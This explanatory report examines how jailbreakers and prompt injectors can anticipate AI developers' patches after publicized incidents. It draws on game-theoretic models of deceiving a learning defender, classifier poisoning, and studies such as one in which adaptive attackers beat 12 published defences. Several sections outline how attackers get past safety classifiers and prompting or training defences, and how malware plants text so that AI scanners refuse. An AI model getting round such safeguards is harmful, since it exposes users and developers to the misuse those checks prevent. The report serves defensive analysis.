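# Attackers who anticipate how AI defenders will respond to publicized incidents

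## What it means to anticipate a defender's response

Companies that offer AI models to the public add safeguards against harmful use, and people keep finding ways around them. A publicized incident is a safeguard failure that becomes known through the news, a research report or a user community. The developer usually responds with a patch, which can be anything from a one-line change in a filter to the withdrawal of a whole feature. Developers have patched in public so often that outsiders can make a fair guess at what the next patch will look like, and an attacker can plan around that guess.

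In a hypothetical case, a newspaper reports on a Friday that a popular chatbot will explain how to open a certain make of bicycle lock if asked to write the explanation as a radio play. The story spreads, and on Monday the developer adds a filter that rejects requests for plays about locks. One thief finds on Tuesday that the old request fails, tries a few alternatives, and gets the explanation by asking for a letter. Another thief reads the story on Friday, guesses that the developer will block plays, and spends the weekend collecting versions that don't involve plays. Both have the explanation by Tuesday night, but only the second thief anticipated the developer's response.

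### Jailbreaks, injections and filters

Both thieves used a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes universal jailbreaks, where the same added text works across many different requests, from those that work for only one or a few prompts.

A prompt injection is hostile text in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model treats as an instruction. The user is often the victim. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists the common countermeasures in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and marking which text is data. All of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that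 has none built in. According to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever stop these attacks completely.

A safety classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor an interaction and stop the main model from responding when they detect a potentially harmful task. A false positive is a harmless input that a classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful input that it lets through. The harmful input or behaviour that any patch leaves unblocked is its blind spot, and a patch that blocks much harmless use to stop a few attacks is an overcorrection.

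### The usual patches

The easiest patch is a keyword rule, which rejects any request containing certain words. Microsoft appears to have used one in March 2024 on the image generator in its Copilot assistant, after Shane Jones, one of its engineers, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the violent and sexual pictures it produced. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), the tool began to reject "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", phrases that had reportedly led to some of those pictures. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. The rule therefore missed some problem images and also blocked harmless requests, since most people who type "pro choice" presumably do not want a violent image.

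A developer can also add examples of the reported attack to a classifier's training data and retrain it. The retrained classifier may catch rewordings that a word list would miss, but it is hard to predict which ones. In refusal training, the developer trains the main model on bad requests paired with refusals, so that it declines such requests without an outside filter.

A tool restriction limits what a model can do, whatever text it produces. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), a reprint of an Ars Technica article by Dan Goodin, describes one. The ShadowLeak attack had ChatGPT build web addresses containing a user's private data. OpenAI stopped the attack by letting ChatGPT open only addresses it had been given in full.

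The bluntest response is to withdraw access. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI limited image generation in its Grok chatbot to paying subscribers after an outcry over sexualized pictures of real women and children. That June, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users after a US export control order.

### Why publicity favours narrow, fast patches

The best measurement of how quickly defenders respond comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how long vendors took to fix reported flaws. It found that public disclosure made vendors who had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. The data don't measure the quality of the patches.

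The evidence for AI is thinner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, compare two of Anthropic's channels for reporting jailbreaks. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons requires acceptance onto a programme and a nondisclosure agreement. Anyone can use the one for cyberattacks, which Anthropic opened after the Fable 5 suspension. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The comparison covers only two channels at one company, and both writers are campaigning for better reporting, but their explanation fits what Anthropic has published about itself. Anthropic's draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks gives a higher score to a technique that is easy to obtain, and the maximum score on that axis to one that is already public. The company proposes to base its response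 on the grade. Outsiders can therefore tell in advance that publicity will raise a jailbreak's priority.

Fixes are often narrow partly because developers make them in haste. A developer can check within minutes that a reported technique has stopped working, but has no comparable way to check that everything like it has stopped working too. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* states this problem most clearly. It describes an attack from late 2023 in which a request to repeat one word endlessly made ChatGPT emit passages of its training data, including personal contact details. The paper names two easy patches, which are to train the model to refuse such requests or to filter out prompts that repeat a word many times. Either would stop the exploit, the particular attack, without fixing the vulnerability, which is that the model has memorized training data and that an odd enough input can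 make it depart from its trained behaviour. The paper adds that people shown an exploit very often turn first to the minimal change that stops it. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag that request as a violation of its terms.

Goodin (2026) sees the same habit across the industry and calls chatbot guardrails "reactive and ad hoc". Grok's later history supports his view. X, the social network on which Grok posts, announced that it would block sexualized images in Grok's public posts. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how Reuters reporters then asked the chatbot directly for degrading pictures of themselves and one another. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January 2026 and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The surge of public images had meanwhile subsided, so the curbs had worked best where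 the images were most visible. The reporters needed no special technique to get past them.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models how much narrow patches slow a defender down. (In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing.) Suppose that N different attacks work and that each round turns up one of them at random. If a patch stops only the attack that turned up, then when k attacks are still open, the next of them takes N/k rounds to turn up on average. Closing all of them therefore takes an average of N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) rounds. If the attacks instead fall into m families of equal size and one patch closes a whole family, the average drops to m(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m). For 1,000 attacks in 20 families, that means about 72 rounds instead of about 7,500. Real patches don't always close a whole family, so the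 model gives each patch only some probability of doing so.

### What a wider filter costs

A developer who wants to cover the whole family can widen the filter. Classifiers typically give each request a score and block everything above a threshold, so the simplest way to catch more attacks is to lower the threshold. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. The old filter catches 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold raises those rates to 90% and 1%.

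| | Old filter | New filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests stopped | 800 | 900 |
| Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 999 | 9,990 |
| Harmful share of everything blocked | 44% | 8% |

The patch stops 100 more harmful requests and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 90 for each extra attack stopped. Both error rates look small, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one, so even a low error rate blocks many of them. Whether the patch is worthwhile depends on what the 100 requests would have led to. Inconveniencing 90 programmers is justified if it prevents a serious attack on a hospital, but not if it only prevents a rude poem.

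The table also makes the new filter look better than it is, because its figures hold only if attackers keep sending the same requests. If they learn what the lower threshold catches and reword their requests to avoid it, the 90% figure will fall. The extra false positives will remain, since ordinary users have no reason to study the filter.

Developers make this tradeoff knowingly. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. CNAS argues that defenders facing the newest attack methods often have to overcorrect. Developers can also loosen their safeguards later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes an update after which the classifier blocks far fewer harmless biology requests. But when a new threat appears, developers will probably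 block more harmless requests. In June 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune, about classifiers for a different kind of request, that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers".

### Three ways to profit from a predictable patch

The obvious benefit to an attacker is knowing what the defender will overlook. An attacker who expects a rule against one phrasing, tool or public channel can put effort into the others, and can save a good technique until the developer is occupied with a different one, as the weekend thief did.

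Overcorrection also helps attackers who want a model to refuse requests rather than produce harmful output. Someone who wants to disrupt a service, or a rival who wants to drive customers away from it, benefits when the filter blocks ordinary work. Someone who wants to hide from an AI system benefits if the system refuses to look, and some malware writers have planted text that seems intended to make AI scanners refuse.

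An attacker can also try to shape the patch. If a developer retrains its classifier on reported attacks, whoever supplies the reports has some influence over what it learns. Planting examples to teach a defence the wrong rule is called poisoning. The attacker might aim to have a harmful pattern labelled harmless, or to tie the "harmful" label to a common, innocent feature so that the classifier blocks it everywhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This is useful to defenders, but it would also give each planted example more weight, though that is an inference about the method rather than an observed attack.

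These aims fit the standard taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which classifies attackers by goal, capability and knowledge. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists the goals as violating a system's availability, integrity or privacy. Slipping through a blind spot attacks integrity, provoking false positives attacks availability, and poisoning can do either.

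### Reacting and anticipating

An anticipating attacker chooses an action because of the patch or refusal it expects, while a reactive attacker changes method after seeing the patch. Reaction alone can be effective. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents took turns attacking and repairing software, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of these rounds, a test confirmed that the original exploit had stopped working, but the attacker read the patch and a later test showed a successful attack. The rounds were part of continuing sessions, so they are not 117 independent trials, and the target was program code rather than a model's safeguards. Still, the attacker did not need to predict the patches, because it could wait and read them.

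It is hard to tell from outcomes whether an attacker anticipated a defender's response. An attacker who strikes again soon after a patch may have foreseen it, or may just have had many other attacks to choose from. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Attackers can also find new jailbreaks quickly. According to CNAS, the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting.

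Better evidence that an attacker anticipated a patch would be preparation that fits the patch and can be shown to predate it, such as dated files of jailbreak variants that avoid the feature the developer later blocked. A stockpile of jailbreaks alone is weaker evidence, because people collect them for many reasons. Attackers' stated intent also counts, whether they state it in messages to each other or in later accounts, though they may be boasting.

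An action alone can be evidence of anticipation if it makes sense only when the actor expects a particular response. Text in a malicious program comes close if it does nothing for the program and would matter only if an AI scanner read it and refused to continue. Some behaviour by people who mean no harm also comes close. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some frustrated researchers publish a vulnerability to force a rapid fix, which would be pointless unless they expected publicity to produce one. But they also mention attention and retaliation as motives, and either would explain publication without any expectation about how the developer will respond.

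## What game theory predicts when the attacker knows how the defender reacts

Game theory can quantify what an attacker gains by foreseeing the defender's response. The standard model is the Stackelberg security game, in which a defender spreads limited protection over several targets and an attacker studies the arrangement before choosing one to attack. The US Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using them to oversee AI systems too.

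### One guard and two targets

The defender covers each target i with some probability cᵢ. With m guards, these probabilities can add up to at most m. A plan that fixes the probabilities but chooses each day's targets at random is called a mixed strategy. An attacker who watches for long enough can work out the probabilities, but can't tell where the guards will be on the day of an attack.

Suppose that the attacker gets Rᵢ for a successful attack on target i and Pᵢ for a failed one, while the defender gets Gᵢ for stopping an attack and Lᵢ for suffering one. An attack on target i is then worth, on average:

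- to the attacker, (1 − cᵢ)Rᵢ + cᵢPᵢ
- to the defender, cᵢGᵢ + (1 − cᵢ)Lᵢ

R is larger than P and G is larger than L, so extra coverage of a target makes an attack there worse for the attacker and better for the defender. In equilibrium, the attacker picks the target that is best for it given the coverage, and the defender chooses its coverage knowing this. If two targets tie, theorists assume that the attacker picks the one the defender would prefer. The defender could always ensure that choice by covering that target very slightly less.

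*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B, and the defender loses 1 at either. If it fails, both get 0. Let c_A and c_B be the probabilities that the guard covers A and B. The attacker then expects 3(1 − c_A) from attacking A and 1 − c_B from attacking B. With a single guard, c_B = 1 − c_A, so the two targets are equally attractive when 3(1 − c_A) = c_A, which gives c_A = 3/4.

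| Chance of guarding A | Chance of guarding B | Attacker's choice | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | A | 3 | −1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | A | 3/2 | −1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | A (tied with B) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| 9/10 | 1/10 | B | 9/10 | −9/10 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 1 | −1 |

The defender does best by guarding A three quarters of the time. Up to that point, guarding A more often lowers the defender's expected loss because the attacker still goes there. Just beyond it, the attacker switches to B, which is usually unguarded, and the expected loss jumps from 1/4 to about 3/4.

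### Guarding whatever the attacker hit last

Now suppose the defender starts from this equilibrium but overreacts to any attack by posting the guard full time at the target just hit. Gan and colleagues don't discuss such a defender, but the outcome follows from their payoffs. After an attack on A, the guard stands at A and the attacker takes B with certainty. The attacker's payoff rises from 3/4 to 1, while the defender's falls from −1/4 to −1, a loss four times as large.

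An attacker who foresees the overreaction can do much better by first attacking B, the target it values less. At the equilibrium coverage, attacks on A and B both have an expected value of 3/4, so an attacker who considers only the current round has no reason to prefer either. But an attack on B draws the guard to B and leaves A open, which makes the next attack worth 3. Over two rounds, attacking B and then A yields 3¾ on average, compared with 1¾ for attacking A and then B. Two attacks would yield 1½ if the defender kept to its equilibrium coverage.

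After that first move, anticipating the defender's response gives the attacker no further advantage. If the defender always guards the target that was attacked last, a purely reactive attacker who can see which target is guarded can attack the other one, averaging 2 a round while the defender loses 1 every round.

The comparison with AI has an obvious weak point, because a patch usually doesn't remove protection from anywhere else. A developer that blocks plays about locks can keep whatever rules it already had about letters. But the same game shows that a patch can backfire even then. Suppose the defender keeps B's coverage at 1/4 and adds enough protection to cover A completely. The attacker moves to B and still expects 3/4. Despite the added protection, the defender now expects −3/4 instead of −1/4, because attacks have moved from a target it usually protected to one it usually didn't.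 This happens only because the defender had already divided its protection in the best way. A defender who had been neglecting A would gain from protecting it more, up to the point where B becomes the better target.

### Misleading a defender who learns

So far we have assumed that the defender knows what each target is worth to the attacker. A real defender has to learn this, for example by trying different coverages and watching which target the attacker picks each time. In the two-target game, an honest attacker picks A until the guard is there more than 3/4 of the time, so the defender can find that threshold by trial and error.

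Gan and colleagues show that the attacker can exploit this by acting as if A were worth only 1. An attacker with those values would switch to B as soon as the guard spent more than half the time at A, so the defender concludes that (1/2, 1/2) is the best coverage. The attacker then hits A and gets 3/2, twice as much as before, while the defender gets −1/2. An attacker who really valued A at 1 would be indifferent between the targets at this coverage, so choosing A doesn't reveal the deception. The tactic is related to poisoning, because the attacker controls the data the defender learns from.

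The pretender loses some payoff by lying while the defender is still learning. Whenever the guard is at A between 1/2 and 3/4 of the time, the pretender has to attack B even though attacking A would give a higher payoff. The loss is 3 − 4c_A, which is never more than 1. Gan and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they expect the learning to be short and the learned coverage to stay in use for a long time. That seems reasonable in this example, because the deception adds 3/4 to the pretender's payoff in each later round, which would make up for even a dozen false answers within 16 rounds.

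The pretender acts as if it values both targets at 1, which makes the game look zero-sum, with one side gaining whatever the other loses. The defender's best coverage in a zero-sum game is the maximin strategy, which makes its worst case as good as possible. Here that strategy is (1/2, 1/2), which gives the defender −1/2 whichever target is attacked. The defender could have worked out this coverage without knowing anything about the attacker.

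Gan and colleagues prove that this holds for security games in general. No matter how the attacker values the targets, at least one optimal lie leads the defender to a maximin strategy. If that strategy leaves no target completely open or completely protected, every optimal lie leads to it, and pretending that the game is zero-sum is one of them.

The proof has two parts. First, the attacker can induce the maximin strategy, because a defender who believes the game is zero-sum will choose it. Second, no lie can do better. If a lie gave the attacker more from some target than any target yields under the leanest maximin coverage, the defender would have to be covering that target less than the maximin strategy does. It would then expect less than its maximin payoff from an attack on that target. But a defender can always get its maximin payoff by playing the maximin strategy, so it would not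 accept less, whatever lie it was told. In the example, the attacker could get more than 3/2 from A only if the defender guarded A less than half the time and expected worse than −1/2, when it could have −1/2 for certain.

The theorem therefore also implies that a defender who falls for the best possible lie ends up no worse off than one who never tried to learn. The defender who guards whatever the attacker hit last gets −1, twice the deceived defender's loss.

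### Committing to a policy

The lie works because the defender always plays whatever looks best given what it has learned. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender should instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that sets its coverage for each thing it might learn about the attacker. The attacker knows the rule and decides what to let the defender learn.

Suppose that, on learning that A seems to be worth 1, the defender guards A with probability 1/2 but B with probability 49/100. An attacker who really had those values would now prefer B. The pretender must attack B too or reveal the lie, and gets 0.51 there, which is less than the 3/4 it would have got by being honest. This small change is enough because the lie relied on an attacker with the pretended values being indifferent between A and B. At (1/2, 1/2), the pretender could therefore attack A, the target it really wanted, without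 revealing the lie.

But this change stops only one lie. The attacker could act as if A were worth 1.1 and would get about 1.43 if the defender responded in the old way. Lowering B's coverage by 0.01 whatever the defender learns would not work either. An honest attacker would then face coverage of 0.75 at A and 0.24 at B and would choose B, raising the defender's expected loss from 0.25 to 0.76. The defender therefore has to choose its responses to all possible reports together.

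For a finite list of possible attackers, Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this. Under the policy it finds, no attacker on the list gains by lying. They tested it on randomly generated games, some with 50 targets, 10 guards and 100 possible attackers. When they drew all the attackers at random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When they made sure the list included a zero-sum attacker, whose interests were exactly opposed to the defender's, the defender lost much more by ignoring deception, and the optimal policy recovered much of that loss. Lying is therefore valuable only if the defender believes the attacker could be zero-sum. Most defenders probably do, since it is natural to imagine an enemy who wants exactly what they fear.

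*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to poaching. A ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and black-market prices determine which area a poacher prefers. When prices favour area 1, the ranger should patrol it 3/4 of the time, which leaves an honest poacher with an expected payoff of 0. When prices are even, the ranger should divide the time equally. If prices favour area 1 but the poacher acts as if they were even, the ranger divides the time equally and the poacher's expected payoff rises to 1.

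The ranger can again use a tie to fix this. The ranger keeps both patrol plans but makes the equal one very slightly unequal, so that a poacher facing even prices would choose area 2. The pretender must then also go to area 2, where the expected payoff is −1/3. If the two price patterns are equally likely, this raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to just under 1/4.

Deception can do far more harm in other games. The same paper constructs one in which accounting for deception could improve the defender's payoff by an arbitrarily large factor. It also gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the follower's lie helps both players by persuading the leader that cooperation is safe.

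### The difficulty of lying well

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* proves that, in general Stackelberg games, no efficient algorithm can find a policy against deception that is meaningfully close to the best one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is easier in security games because an attack's payoff depends only on the coverage of the target attacked.

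*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can always efficiently compute a near-optimal set of false payoffs to report, even when it may report any payoffs it likes. The method starts from a threat: the follower responds as it wishes to the strategy it wants the leader to choose, and responds to every other strategy in the way that hurts the leader most. This convinces the leader as long as the desired outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff.

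A real follower would rarely respond so spitefully, and the leader might notice that no preferences could explain the pattern. Birmpas and colleagues therefore also show how to construct false payoffs that make the follower's behaviour consistent. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) points out that outside security games, the best lie doesn't have to make the game look zero-sum.

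These results suggest that attackers have the easier calculation, but the two problems are set up differently. The leader in the hard problem has to prepare for many possible followers at once, while the follower in the easy one only has to mislead a leader whose payoffs it already knows.

### Opponents who plan ahead

The models above treat learning as a stage that ends before the real game begins, but an AI developer keeps learning because every new attack can lead to a new patch. Later work studies defenders who keep learning while the attacker plays.

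Many learning algorithms come with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means their average payoff over time comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight. This guarantee doesn't protect against manipulation. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a follower who knows both players' payoffs and limits its own responses so that the leader's algorithm settles on the action the follower wants. The leader, who sees only its own rewards, is still choosing the best action given those responses.

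*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) puts the learner in the follower's position, which may be closer to that of a developer with a predictable patching habit. The other player can get the usual benefit of moving first by repeating the same strategy until the learner adapts to it. The paper calls an algorithm manipulable if, in some game, the other player can keep getting more than this benefit.

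*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the defender react more slowly. An attacker who lies gives up some payoff now to change the defender's behaviour later. Suppose the attacker values a payoff one round away at γ times a payoff today, where γ is less than 1, and no round is worth more than 1. If the defender waits D rounds before using what it has observed, the attacker can gain at most γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + …, which equals γᴰ/(1 − γ), from the lie. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, that is about 0.05, so the attacker won't tell a lie that requires giving up more than this.

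The result depends heavily on how patient the attacker is. With γ at 0.99, the attacker can still gain up to 60 under the same 50-round delay, and reducing that to 0.05 takes a delay of about 760 rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that a defender can often learn efficiently despite such delays, and they extend some of their algorithms to cases in which the defender doesn't know γ.

A developer could hardly leave a publicized jailbreak open for 50 rounds to discourage lying, and publicity pushes developers to respond faster anyway. But the developer might block the reported technique at once and wait before using the incident to change a broader classifier. That would preserve some of the benefit of delay, although none of these papers tests it on an AI system.

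Other results favor the learner. Albert and Dawkins (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, find that in Stackelberg games a leader can gain on average from learning about a fully strategic follower. This contrasts with a well-known argument from the study of pricing that a seller can't learn much from a buyer who knows the seller is learning. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a follower who knows exactly how the leader learns but has a limited budget for distorting the evidence. In one of its examples, the distortion helps the leader by partly cancelling an error already built into the leader's method. Knowing the defender's learning rule therefore doesn't guarantee that an attacker can benefit from it.

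### From guards to chatbots

Researchers have begun to apply Stackelberg games directly to jailbreaks, but they disagree on who should move first. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker chooses a prompt expecting the defender to give its best reply, and the defender answers after reading it. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat the defender as the leader in each round because the attacker sees the defender's answer before writing the next prompt.

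In Han and Zhu's model, a jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, and every other outcome gives both of them 0. The model does not penalize overcorrection, so a defender that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Their experiments test a defence called the Purple Agent. It stores prompts that have worked as jailbreaks, simulates further attacks to find more, and blocks any new prompt that closely resembles a stored one. The opponent is an automated search that varies earlier prompts and learns from the model's answers. Against DeepSeek-V3, the stronger version of this search averaged 79 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. In shorter tests of 100 rounds, the defence cut successful jailbreaks by about 62% on DeepSeek-V3 but only about 20% on Llama-3.1-70B. These figures are averages of five runs, and individual runs varied a good deal.

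Han and Zhu argue that the defence spares ordinary users because it rarely blocks prompts, but they report no tests on harmless requests. In their experiments, only the defender looks ahead. The attacker learns from refusals but never chooses a prompt to influence what the defence will store.

Applying the deception results to AI systems requires several further assumptions. One is that the attacker knows the defender's payoffs well enough to choose a useful lie. Outsiders know something about developers' priorities, since Anthropic has published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks. They know much less about how harmful a developer considers a false positive, or how many engineers it can assign to a patch.

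The models also have a single attacker who stays in the game and benefits from any earlier sacrifice. In practice there are many jailbreakers. Someone who holds back a strong technique to mislead a developer makes the whole sacrifice, while every other jailbreaker shares the benefit, and one of them may publish the technique in the meantime. Deception therefore seems more likely from an organized group with a lasting interest in one system. Exploiting an overreaction requires much less, because even a newcomer can attack whatever the defender has left open.

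Finally, the attacker must be able to observe the defender's strategy. This is reasonable to assume for a public chatbot, which anyone can test as often as they like. The developer may be worse off than the defender in a security game. A guard who moves at random may turn up during any attack, but an attacker who has found a gap in a chatbot's defences can expect to exploit it again until the next patch, unless the developer randomizes those defences.

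Policy commitment works only if the attacker knows the rule and believes the defender will keep to it. In the two-target game, committing means deliberately protecting B a little less than the defender could. A developer facing public criticism after an incident would find that hard to justify, even if the mathematics supported it.

### Metal detectors and other forms of terrorism

Terrorism offers a real case in which defenders hardened one target and researchers counted attacks on others. Airports in the United States and elsewhere installed metal detectors in January 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly figures on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They related each type of attack to past levels of the other types and looked for shifts after particular policies took effect.

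After the detectors arrived, aircraft hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies similarly reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley reviewed five studies of airport security in 2006. Tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies. The reviewers found no statistically significant effect on the combined total.

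Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university, describes this as a one-for-one replacement of hijackings by other complex attacks such as kidnappings. That is stronger than the review justifies, because a statistically insignificant total doesn't mean that the two changes cancelled out exactly. Four of the five studies also used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988, so they aren't independent confirmations. The evidence for some substitution is good, but the exact amount is less certain.

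The explanation in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) is close to the logic of the security game. A terrorist group divides its resources so that the last dollar spent on each kind of attack brings the same expected gain. Metal detectors make hijacking more expensive, so the group moves money and people to other kinds of attack. This resembles the version of the two-target game in which the defender adds protection at A and leaves B unchanged.

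As in that game, the switch can leave the defender worse off. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) says the detectors seem to have increased casualties in some instances, because terrorists mainly turned to kidnappings, which hurt more people than hijackings did in the 1970s. Hijackers also got around the detectors. Some used plastic guns, and in the early 1980s others threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they said was flammable.

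This evidence supports the prediction that attackers switch targets when defenders harden one. It doesn't show that terrorists anticipated the hardening, because the detectors were in plain view and they could simply respond to them.

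## Experiments with attackers who can study the defence

AI safeguards are usually less visible than the metal detectors that hijackers faced, but an attacker can learn how a safeguard works by reading a paper about it, or by sending it requests and seeing what gets through. Several recent experiments have given attackers one or both of these advantages.

### Why old attacks make a defence look strong

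Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on a static benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks that worked against some earlier model. Because they can study the collection while designing the defence, a low attack success rate mainly shows that the defence stops attacks they already knew about. For example, a filter that rejects requests for radio plays would score perfectly on a benchmark of such requests, but the thief could still get the explanation by asking for a letter instead.

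*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of knowledge that a test can give the attacker. A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model. A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence exists but not which rule it applies. A rule-aware attacker knows the exact rule and can optimize against it. Someone who anticipates a patch falls between the last two, because they can make a good guess at the rule but can't be certain of it.

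Reš and colleagues' defence inserts punctuation into the user's prompt to disrupt the wording that jailbreaks rely on. Across 33 models, it cut the share of replies that mostly or completely answered a harmful request from 49.8% to 26.9%. But they tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. They don't claim that it withstands attackers who know the rule for inserting punctuation, and note that papers on this kind of defence commonly leave such attackers out.

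### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their methods to suit the defence. In the original evaluations, the reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

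| Kind | Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an instruction tuned against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
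| Training | StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 94% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Screens text with a separate classifier | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
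| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a hidden key | Over 80% |
| Secret | MELON | Runs the model twice with different instructions and compares its actions | 95% |

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The figures for the filters and the first two prompting defences are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's is for Llama 3.3 70B. Data Sentinel's figure is how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's.

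Every attacker repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the most promising attempts to write new ones. The gradient attacker used the model's internal workings to calculate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time. For the reinforcement-learning attacker, they gave a language model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, then trained it by rewarding successful attacks. The search attacker had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts while a second model scored them, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

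The contestants and the search attacker both tried the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The defences may still have helped, even though the human attackers reached 100%. In one scenario, 0.4% of submissions against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. In other pairings a larger share succeeded with the defence than without it, perhaps because different people were trying. The search attacker was less successful against GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, succeeding 75% of the time with no added defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr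 and colleagues expect that a larger budget would overcome this too, but they didn't test it.

### Why training, filters and secrets fell short

Training on known attacks works badly because an attacker can deliberately look for something the training examples left out. StruQ's training, for instance, did not prepare the model for text that imitated messages from the system itself. Most uses of machine learning don't have this problem because future cases resemble past ones closely enough for a model to generalize.

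The search attacker didn't need very original attacks, and Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those it produced. They compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Generating new attacks against the current version of the classifier throughout training did help, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that this sort of training stays brittle when the generated examples cover too few strategies. Retraining after each new attack, known as rapid response, is another way to widen the coverage.

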